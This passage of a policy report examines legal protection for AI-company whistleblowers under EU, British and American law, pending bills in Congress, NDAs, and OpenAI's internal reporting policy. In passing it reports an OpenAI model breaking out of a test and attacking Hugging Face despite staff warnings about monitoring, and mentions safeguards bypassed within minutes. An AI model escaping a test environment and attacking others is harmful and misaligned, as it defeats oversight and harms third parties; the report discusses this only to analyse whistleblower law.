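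Even on the Commission's view, an employee could rely on the Directive if the same facts suggested a breach of another covered law, for example because a chatbot exposed users' personal data. Someone who reported only an AI Act breach in July 2026 and lost her job in September would have a weaker claim, because protection under the Directive depends on what she reasonably believed when she reported.

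### British law

The Directive does not apply in Britain, which left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. British protection comes from the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added a set of rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the following:

- a crime
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
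- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

British law treats danger to health or safety as a separate category from lawbreaking, so a Google DeepMind employee in London can report a danger that breaks no law. She doesn't have to work on the safety team, and the danger can threaten a single person. The chatbot that makes some users' psychosis worse would probably count as such a danger, although it falls outside SB 53's rule on danger.

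The harm must have happened, be happening or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), which concerned a possible breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. That reading could be a problem for a researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. She could reasonably answer that people are in danger when they face a serious risk, even if they will probably escape harm. How a tribunal would treat a forecast about frontier AI is uncertain.

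British law also covers reports of breaches of foreign law. If a London employee told her manager that the company had violated SB 53 or the AI Act, the law would treat this as a report about a legal obligation.

Britain protects fewer kinds of people than the EU does. Its rules cover employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally, but generally not volunteers, shareholders or people who run their own business. Protection starts on the first day of a job, according to CIPD, the professional body for human-resources staff.

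The worker most easily qualifies for protection by telling her employer or a lawyer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", an outside recipient the government has named for particular subjects, if she reasonably believes that the allegation is substantially true and within that recipient's remit. The government's guide *Whistleblowing* (2023) gives the example of Ofcom, the communications regulator, for malpractice in broadcasting. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear to have been on the list before 2026. The government added recipients and changed some remits on 2 June 2026, according to the guide's record of updates, so anyone planning a report should check the current list.

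If no listed body covers her concern, she can still tell her employer, but an outside report has to meet stricter conditions, as does any report to a journalist. She must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. She also normally needs to have raised the matter before, or to have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. This last requirement does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious", which should include a credible danger of mass casualties. A tribunal would still ask why she chose a newspaper over a confidential recipient.

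An agreement between a worker and her employer is void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This applies to severance agreements as well as NDAs. But someone employed by a British subsidiary may also have signed a share agreement with its American parent. Since the parent is not technically her employer, it might argue that the rule does not cover that agreement.

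Britain is considering wider reforms. The government published a review of the whistleblowing rules in July 2025, and the suggestions listed in its *Appendices A to K* include a broader definition of "worker" and more prescribed persons for particular industries. Dearden (2026), a business minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Disclosure of Information* that the government would consult on the rules in summer 2026.

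According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), the Employment Rights Act 2025 also voids NDA terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, with some exceptions still to be settled. The department expected the detailed regulations to come into force in 2027. This reform would not help a researcher who wants to publish a failed safety test.

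### An employee in Dublin or London

Suppose an evaluator works for the Irish subsidiary of a Californian AI company. She finds that her team can bypass the safeguards on a newly released model within minutes. She tells her manager, who does nothing, so she reports the result in confidence to the AI Office, and the company dismisses her. Her contract states that Californian law applies and requires all disputes to be arbitrated in San Francisco. A colleague at the company's London subsidiary has the same contract, makes the same reports and is also dismissed.

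Irish law protects the Dublin employee despite the terms of her contract. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a company and an employee can choose which law governs their contract, but that choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where she normally works. The arbitration clause cannot block her retaliation claim either. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 also covers dangers to health or safety, so she might win even if the company had complied with the AI Act.

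Britain kept the Rome I rule after leaving the EU, and the Employment Rights Act applies to people who ordinarily work in Britain, whatever law their contract names. The London employee can therefore take her case to a British employment tribunal. British law protects her report to her manager. But the AI Office is not her employer and is unlikely to be a prescribed person, so her report to it would have to meet the stricter conditions. The company could argue that it dismissed her for reporting to the AI Office and that this report was not protected.

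| | Dublin | London |
|---|---|---|
| When she wins a dismissal claim | The company cannot prove other justified grounds | Her protected disclosure was the main reason |
| Time to ask for an urgent order while the case continues | 21 days after dismissal | 7 days after dismissal |
| Limit on compensation for unfair dismissal | Five years' pay | None |

If the Dublin employee earned €160,000 a year, she could receive up to €800,000. The London employee could in theory receive more, but her claim would be harder to win. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 review, reports that only about 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed in employment tribunals and that claimants' legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. The 4% figure may understate claimants' success if the total includes claims settled before a hearing.

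Neither woman could easily sue for retaliation in the United States. American courts have generally refused to apply the anti-retaliation rules in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to people who work abroad, and California's employment laws mainly cover work done in California. Both women could still report securities violations to the SEC and seek an award. About 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States, according to AIWI.

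The Californian parent, however, might be able to sue the Dublin employee in America if she had signed an NDA or share agreement directly with it that named Californian courts. The Directive forbids holding her liable for a qualifying report, but it doesn't bind an American judge. The federal immunity for trade secrets might not cover a report to a foreign regulator either. She could ask the judge to refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds, perhaps citing Irish law, but the result would be hard to predict.

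If the parent won damages, it would normally need an Irish or British court's help to collect money held in those countries. An Irish court might well refuse to enforce a judgment that punished someone for a report that EU law protects. It could also treat the American lawsuit as further retaliation, and the Directive requires member states to penalise people who bring abusive lawsuits against whistleblowers. These defences would do less to protect assets in the United States, which may include most of an AI employee's savings if their shares are in an American brokerage account.

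Protection depends much more on where an employee works than on her citizenship. An American who normally works in Dublin has the same protection as her Irish colleagues. A colleague in San Francisco with a Californian contract can also use the AI Office's channel, but AIWI warns that EU law would not protect her from retaliation.

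## What the bills before Congress would change

Congress is considering several bills that would protect AI staff who report dangers, but it had passed none of them by the start of December 2026. Sayidali and colleagues think the strongest is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect staff in every state, including those who report a danger that isn't illegal.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

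As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It would therefore apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as to a company that develops it. It would protect them if they reasonably believe they are reporting one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
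- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, which warned that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's secrets, was probably about the kind of security lapse the bill describes. But the bill would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers, who are not on the list of recipients.

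An employee who faces retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could take the case to a federal jury. The burden of proof would be the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the bill would protect an OpenAI engineer who had reported her concerns only to her manager. No contract could take these rights away, and the company could not force her into arbitration first.

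A whistleblower may have less time to act than the bill's supporters suggest. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, read the bill as giving her six years from the retaliation, or three years from when she learns the key facts if that is later, with a maximum of ten years. But those limits apply only to a lawsuit, and she must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill takes its rules for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline, which it does not extend. Devin Kim would have missed both this deadline and the one under Sarbanes-Oxley.

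The table compares the bill with SB 53's rule on reporting danger.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and paid contractors of almost any business |
| Danger | Could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Substantial and specific", with no minimum number of victims |
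| Lost pay | Not mentioned | Doubled, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | Still allowed | Banned for these claims |
| Job back during the case | A court can order it | The Labor Department can order it after a preliminary finding |

Gitau and colleagues want to add court orders that would keep whistleblowers in their jobs while their cases continue. This would help, because judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the Labor Department's preliminary orders.

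### Why it has not passed

Senator Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. A year after the bill's introduction, BillTrack50 still listed the referral to committee as the bill's latest action.

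In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500, which does not name an objector. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Grassley's bill may have been one of the two.

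Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 1 December lawmakers were still arguing over what to add to the final version, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the amendment survives, AI staff could have federal protection within weeks. If it doesn't, both it and Grassley's bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

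Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Four of the bill's seven Senate sponsors are Democrats, so it may get more support in committee. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. President Trump could also veto it. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

### Would federal law displace state protections?

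The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention state whistleblower laws, so employees could probably use both the Act and state law. Other bills could remove some state protections.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft, on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say that, like Grassley's bill, it would protect reports made inside or outside a company and prevent forced arbitration, but they call it a step forward only "to an extent". In July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

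The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. Saxena's summary mentions no whistleblower protections. Even without them, the new duties would help staff in California, where section 1102.5 already protects employees who report violations of federal law.

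For three years, unless Congress extended the period, the June draft would also block state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If SB 53's whistleblower rules also stopped applying, an evaluator in California who reported a danger that broke no law could lose her protection. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably stay in force, because they do not regulate how companies build models.

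Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, which would override SB 53. After AI safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would update the override provision. If Congress overrides SB 53 before passing its own whistleblower protections, some AI staff will be worse off than they are now.

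### Danger or lawbreaking

A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking gives employers and employees a written rule to check, whereas people can disagree about whether something is dangerous. But the law often takes years to catch up with new technology. Bullock and Arnold cite Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts did not settle the legal status of its successors until 2005. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model might break out of a test and attack another company, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

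Grassley's bill protects reports of danger, but only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues want to delete this condition, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They probably overstate the burden, because the whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

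The condition causes a bigger problem when someone first reports a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model's safeguards don't work, tells her manager on Tuesday and loses her job on Friday. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when she made her report. She would have been safer waiting for the company to do nothing and then going to a regulator, though companies say they want the opposite. The condition excludes complaints about dangers that a company is already handling well, but Congress could exclude those and still protect the first warning.

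The bill also does not cover violations of state law, so it would protect a report that a company had broken SB 53 only if the report also concerned a danger, a security lapse or a federal violation. State law already protects many such reports, but contractors in California would gain from the broader wording that Gitau and colleagues propose.

### Penalising contracts before they silence anyone

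The bill would stop a company from using an NDA against someone who had made a protected report, but it would not punish the company for writing the NDA. Gitau and colleagues want a ban, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, on any agreement that an employee could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. They argue that the bill helps people who know their rights and are willing to take a risk, but not the larger group who stay silent because they believe the contract binds them.

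A company could break the law through clumsy drafting, even if nobody had stayed silent because of it, but it could avoid most of that risk by adding a clear exception for government reports, which many templates already include. Enforcing the ban is a harder problem, because the SEC enforces its own rule but Grassley's bill gives no agency the power to fine companies. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Congress would have to make sure that these fines also covered illegal contracts.

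### Equity

The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of someone's employment "or post-employment". A former employee could therefore argue that her company broke the law by excluding her from a tender offer because of her report. But the bill does not mention equity, and Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that defines taking back equity as retaliation. To protect people who cannot sell their shares elsewhere, that sentence would also need to mention tender offers.

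It is also unclear whether "back pay" includes shares an employee would have earned if she had kept her job. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earns $560,000, half in cash and half in equity, and is out of work for a year. If back pay includes only cash, doubling it gives her $560,000, roughly what she lost. If it also includes equity, she gets $1.12 million. Without equity, the doubling would mostly make up for the lost shares rather than give the company an extra reason not to retaliate.

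Employers can reply that nobody knows what a private company's shares will be worth, so a court might award far too much. Courts have called such losses speculative. That uncertainty is a good reason to let judges choose a sensible valuation method, but an award that leaves out equity is also inaccurate. The problem is smaller at a listed company such as Anthropic, whose shares have a daily price.

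Visas give employers similar leverage, because a foreign researcher who loses her job may also lose her right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continues, if she can credibly show that her employer's retaliation put her visa at risk.

### Unpaid outside testers

The bill protects people from retaliation by whoever pays them, so it covers a freelance tester whom an AI company hires directly. It probably does not protect a researcher at an outside organisation such as METR from the AI company whose model she tests, and it leaves out academics who test models for free. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

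Companies need to be able to cut off testers who break the rules, and they might invite fewer outside testers if ending access could lead to a lawsuit. Congress could reduce this risk by protecting testers only when they lose access because they reported to the government. It would also need a different remedy, because double back pay would give an unpaid tester nothing. Restoring the tester's access would be more useful, though a court might find it hard to supervise a relationship the company no longer wanted.

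Anthropic's draft would require some outside testers to register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. A company would find it harder to accuse a tester of disloyalty for making a report that the law required.

### Rewards

Grassley's bill offers no reward for reporting. The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each, though a few very large awards raise the average. A payment of that size could compensate an AI researcher for losing her equity. But rewards may also encourage people to go to the government before they tell their managers, as Debevoise warned.

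A reward programme like the SEC's would be hard to create for warnings about dangers that involve no illegal conduct. SEC awards come out of penalties, and a company that had done nothing illegal would normally pay none. Congress would have to fund the rewards another way and decide how much a warning was worth, perhaps before anyone knew whether it was right.

Some AI staff could already earn a reward under the False Claims Act, as The Legal 500 points out. That law lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. An employee might use it if her company lied about a model's safety tests to win a government contract.

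### Disclosures to the press

The bill would not protect someone who goes to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosures of unclassified information if an earlier report has produced no adequate action, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up.

Federal employees already have some protection for disclosing information directly to the public, although such disclosure has been described as unprecedented in American whistleblower law. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to cut marshals from some flights. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure, so he could claim whistleblower protection.

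AI companies can reasonably object to public disclosure, because publishing how a safeguard fails can help attackers before anyone fixes it. An exception for imminent danger could require the employee to reveal no more than the public needs to know. The exception for fear of retaliation is harder to defend, because so many insiders fear retaliation that the exception could cover most disclosures to the press.

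### Objections from industry and sceptics of regulation

In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition to Grassley's bill. They noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, both of whom they describe as libertarian-minded, had reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower rules. Such rules put little burden on companies, which can comply simply by not retaliating. Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, was also leading an attempt to block state AI laws at the time.

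Senator Rand Paul has expressed broader scepticism about AI legislation. He blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

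Paul's objection was not about whistleblowers, but it also applies, less strongly, to Grassley's bill, which is very broad too. The bill defines AI to include most software that learns from data, apart from common products such as word processors, and almost any employer could face a claim. The objection is weaker here because the bill would not require anyone to change a product. Still, a senator worried about lawsuits against hospitals and banks could reasonably ask to limit the bill to frontier developers.

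The bill also gives companies reason to worry about trade secrets. An employee could send technical details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill, unlike the federal trade secret immunity, doesn't require her to do so in confidence. Adding that requirement would protect companies' secrets without stopping employees from reporting to the government.

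## Why insiders stay silent even when they would probably win

A whistleblower law helps only people who know about it and trust it. One insider may believe her NDA forbids a report that the law protects. Another may know she would win a lawsuit but be unable to pay for one. Both may stay silent even if companies almost never sue, so fear of a lawsuit is a separate question from how likely one is.

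### How NDAs deter people without a lawsuit

The main official study is *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Members of Congress Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan had asked GAO how NDAs affect people's willingness to report wrongdoing to federal agencies. GAO interviewed officials at four agencies, including the SEC, and specialists at six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. It chose both groups by judgement rather than at random.

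Specialists at most of the six organisations said that an NDA can deter reports if it is too restrictive or does not specify which reports it allows. They thought that courts would probably not enforce very broad wording, but that employees may not know this. Specialists at two organisations added that the cost of a lawyer may put people off, even if they only want to find out what their contract permits.

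This testimony comes from people who have seen many cases, but GAO did not survey employees, so it cannot say how many stayed silent or how many would have spoken under a clearer contract. Some of the organisations, such as the Government Accountability Project, also campaign for stronger protection.

Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told the auditors that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of an NDA. Some NDAs require signers to tell the company if law enforcement contacts them. These signers sometimes answered the FTC only after warning the company under investigation, which gave it time to prepare.

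The FTC said in 2023 that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable, but it has no power to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. An employee who tells the FTC that her AI company lied to customers about safety may therefore not need to fear her NDA. She may still have reason to fear for her job, unless a state law such as California's section 1102.5 protects her.

### Why employers keep terms they may not be able to enforce

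Employers run little risk by using overbroad terms. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to obstruct whistleblowers since its programme began in 2011, or two or three a year across the American economy. Employers can also make legal threats easily, since a company lawyer can write a cease-and-desist letter in an afternoon, while the recipient may have to hire a lawyer to find out whether it has any legal force. According to Transformer, an AI company sent Karl Koch's organisation such a letter after the organisation asked the company's staff whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

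Much of the research on this question concerns noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. GAO surveyed 446 private employers for *Noncompete Agreements* (2023). Among those that used noncompetes, 73% said they rarely or never enforced them and 6% said they did so frequently. Glasner and Fikri infer that employers may care more about discouraging workers from leaving than about protecting legitimate interests. That is plausible, but some employers may have had few breaches to pursue. The CHRO Association, which represents large companies' heads of personnel, objected that the sample consisted mostly of smaller employers and that its own survey of large ones had produced quite different results.

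GAO found evidence that few workers negotiate their noncompetes, because they don't know what the clause is, want the job anyway, or see the clause only after accepting the offer.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, used survey data on about 11,500 Americans to study how workers respond to noncompetes. People with noncompetes changed jobs less often, even in states that do not enforce them. Many cited the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially if they thought a lawsuit was likely. In a later experiment, Prescott and Starr told workers whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed workers' beliefs and plans, but unenforceable clauses still affected their decisions.

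Research on online employer reviews suggests that workers speak more freely when the law limits what an NDA can cover. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* reports that mentions of harassment rose 24% after new laws limited NDAs. The section of each review that lists an employer's faults grew by about 8%, while the section that lists its merits did not change. Reviewers also became less likely to hide who they were. The size of the effect may not carry over to AI researchers, because revealing a secret test result is much riskier than reviewing a bad manager.

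### What AI staff say about their fears

The evidence about AI staff is much weaker. The most quoted figures come from the anonymous survey by Koch's organisation, AIWI. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern, and none was confident that regulators would understand it.

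AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign page that quotes some of the answers, does not give the number of respondents or explain how AIWI recruited them. A unanimous answer about regulators suggests the group was small. Staff who worry about safety are probably more willing to answer questions from a whistleblowers' organisation, so the percentages may overstate how common these fears are.

The individual answers still show how fear can discourage employees from asking questions. One employee knew little about the company's procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. At such a company, an employee could draw suspicion just by trying to find out her rights.

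Not knowing where to report can also lead people to take more legal risk. One respondent quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought that going anonymously to journalists might be the most effective way to raise an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. American law gives disclosures to journalists the least protection. Someone who doesn't know that she can report to the Attorney General may say nothing, or may go to journalists, where a company could most easily sue her.

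AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about who employs them. To filter out impostors, the researchers ask about trivial details that only people inside these companies should know and look for contradictory answers. AIWI had published no results by June 2026. The respondents will still be volunteers, and the survey collects so little about them that it will be hard to tell whether they are typical.

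### A small chance of ruin

An example with invented figures shows why a person might stay silent even if she expects to win. A former researcher has $2 million of vested equity, $500,000 in savings and future earnings worth $1.5 million, for a total of $4 million. She is considering a confidential report to a regulator. If the company sues her, she will win, but she will have to pay $500,000 for her own defence, a little more than Tyler Shultz's parents paid in the Theranos affair.

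| What could go wrong | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sues her | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| She loses all her equity | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Other AI companies won't hire her | 5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | | $3,500,000 | $100,000 |

Her expected loss is $100,000, or 2.5% of what she has, and the lawsuit accounts for only a tenth of that loss. But if everything goes wrong, she loses $3.5 million, including all her savings and shares, and is left with only $500,000 of her future earnings.

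The chance of that worst case depends on whether the three losses happen together. If they are independent, it is one in 50,000. If the company always takes her equity when it sues, and other employers always shun anyone it sues, the chance is one in 50. The expected loss is $100,000 in both cases, so it can't be used alone to judge the risk of ruin, which is a thousand times higher in the second. The losses probably do cluster to some extent, because a company angry enough to sue a former employee is also more likely to exclude her from share sales and speak badly of her.

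Economists often model caution by assuming that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one starts with $4 million or $400,000. On that assumption, and with the losses as clustered as possible, the researcher would pay up to $196,000 to avoid the risk, nearly twice the expected loss. A colleague with the same risks but only $100,000 in savings would pay up to about $282,000. The next table shows how two kinds of help would change the first researcher's position, assuming that a clear statute halves the chance of each loss, which is also an invented figure.

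| | Expected loss | Certain loss she would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| No help | $100,000 | $196,000 |
| Free legal defence | $90,000 | $143,000 |
| Clear statute | $50,000 | $99,000 |
| Both | $45,000 | $72,000 |

Free legal help lowers the expected loss by only $10,000, but it is worth $53,000 to her because it helps most in the worst case. It also spares her from finding cash while she cannot sell her shares. AIWI offers insiders a network of vetted lawyers and access to funding. The Cognitive Revolution reports that this support can sometimes include help with litigation costs, so an insider would need to ask before she speaks whether the money would cover a full defence.

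A statute lowers the expected loss more, because it can discourage the company from retaliating in the first place. The Institute for Law & AI argues that such laws also show potential whistleblowers that governments value what they do. But it may be too optimistic to assume that every risk is halved. Replying to a reader of its forum post *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI pointed out that retaliation still happens in the EU, where the law requires internal reporting channels. Sometimes reports go straight to the managers involved in the misconduct, and sometimes the company moves the whistleblower, rather than the person responsible, to another team.

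The insider's expected loss depends more on the risk to her career than on the lawsuit. About half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered harm to their careers. The sample consists of famous cases, so it probably overstates the danger of a confidential report. But if her chance of career harm were 40% instead of 5%, her expected loss would rise to $450,000, and free legal help would barely reduce it.

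The example also leaves out any benefit of speaking up. If her report prevents a disaster, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, while she bears the losses. A purely self-interested person would therefore stay silent at almost any level of risk unless she expected a reward. Most potential whistleblowers presumably care about other people too, but they have to weigh an uncertain benefit to strangers against a loss their own families would share.

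### Pressures outside the law

Some insiders stay silent because they are not sure they have found a real problem. According to *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), an announcement by OAISIS (now AIWI), a year of research had shown that the lack of a trusted, neutral source of advice was a major obstacle. An evaluator who is unsure what a test result means would want to ask an outside expert, but describing the result could breach her NDA. She may therefore have to decide whether to take that risk before anyone independent has told her whether the result is serious.

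Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing project was inadequate and the early safety measures did not work. He had no support organisation to turn to, so he consulted friends who worked on AI safety and then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, he lost his place in the testing programme for doing so. Because of this experience, he now supports and donates to AIWI, so he is not a neutral witness to the need for it.

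Others stay silent because they doubt that anyone would act on a report, and legal protection does little to change that. AIWI found that some staff suspected an internal report would achieve nothing or even be a trap. A specialist told GAO that some organisations put a person known for retaliating in charge of receiving reports. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack apparently were not punished, but the tests went ahead anyway. A colleague who learned this might reasonably conclude that warnings were useless.

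Foreign staff on work visas face extra pressure. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. A retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley normally takes 180 days to reach a federal court. She could continue the case from abroad, but even if she won, a court could not easily restore the life she had in the United States.

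Loyalty can keep people silent even if they are not afraid. A researcher may like the colleagues whose work she would be criticising, and much of their wealth, like hers, depends on the company's shares. They may also come under suspicion if she leaks, as happened when OpenAI's investigators asked several people to unlock their phones. She may also worry that a scandal would help competitors she believes are less careful. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research suggesting that workplace culture also stops engineers from acting on risks they understand. The researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

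The industry's small size makes all of this worse. One of GAO's specialists said people may expect some retaliation at work but see being blacklisted across their field as a greater harm. An engineer who trains frontier models has a handful of possible employers in the United States. Devin Kim found a good job at a nonprofit, but someone who wants to keep building the most capable models could not do so there.

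### Whether warnings about retaliation deter people

Campaigners who publicise what whistleblowers suffer could frighten the people they want to help. AIWI has published six named and 16 anonymous cases that document how speaking out harmed people. As with news reports, an engineer who reads mainly about such cases will probably overestimate her own risk. Campaigners who want Congress to pass a law also have a reason to stress how badly current law protects whistleblowers.

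This objection is strongest when a warning is out of date. Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI employees had no dedicated whistleblower protection, which was true then. A safety evaluator in California who reads their paper today might not learn that SB 53 now protects her.

It is much less clear that these campaigns have silenced many people. AIWI says that in a recent twelve-month period, far more insiders spoke anonymously through journalists than in public. This suggests fear may change how people speak as well as whether they do, though nobody can count those who said nothing. Too much reassurance would also be dangerous, because an insider who believed she was safe might give documents to a reporter without first asking a lawyer.

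Whenever campaigners describe what happened to earlier whistleblowers, they can avoid both mistakes by also explaining which disclosures the law protects and where to get free advice. Prescott and Starr's experiment suggests that accurate information would change some people's decisions, but others would still comply with a clause they knew was unenforceable.

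## Where an insider can report

Who an insider reports to affects whether the law protects her, whether she can stay anonymous and whether anything changes. An AI company can delay a dangerous release within hours, but it can also fire her. A regulator can force the company to hand over documents, but the regulator's staff may not be able to judge what the documents show.

### OpenAI's reporting policy

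In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and it issued a much longer version in January 2026. Staff and contractors can take a concern to a manager or the compliance team, among others. They can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with people who withhold their names. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot see the technical data that would identify them.

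OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases it contacts the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation.

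At OpenAI, an evaluator who reports that a model's safeguards are weak gets a review, which the company says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can take the matter to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but they can also conclude that the appropriate people have already decided. If executives knew about the weak safeguards and released the model anyway, the review could end there. That may be reasonable when experts disagree about a forecast, but it does little for an employee who thinks the executives are the problem.

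AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new version of the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. But AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from executives and the legal department. It also found no way to appeal, and doubted that the promise of no retaliation gives staff any rights they could enforce in court beyond those they already have by statute. The promise not to share identifying information without the reporter's consent appears only in the policy's appendix for the European Union.

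OpenAI's list of misconduct also includes leaks to the media, the use of unapproved communication channels and, "unless protected by law", taking documents outside its systems. A researcher who discusses a danger with an outside expert on Signal could therefore be reported through the same line.

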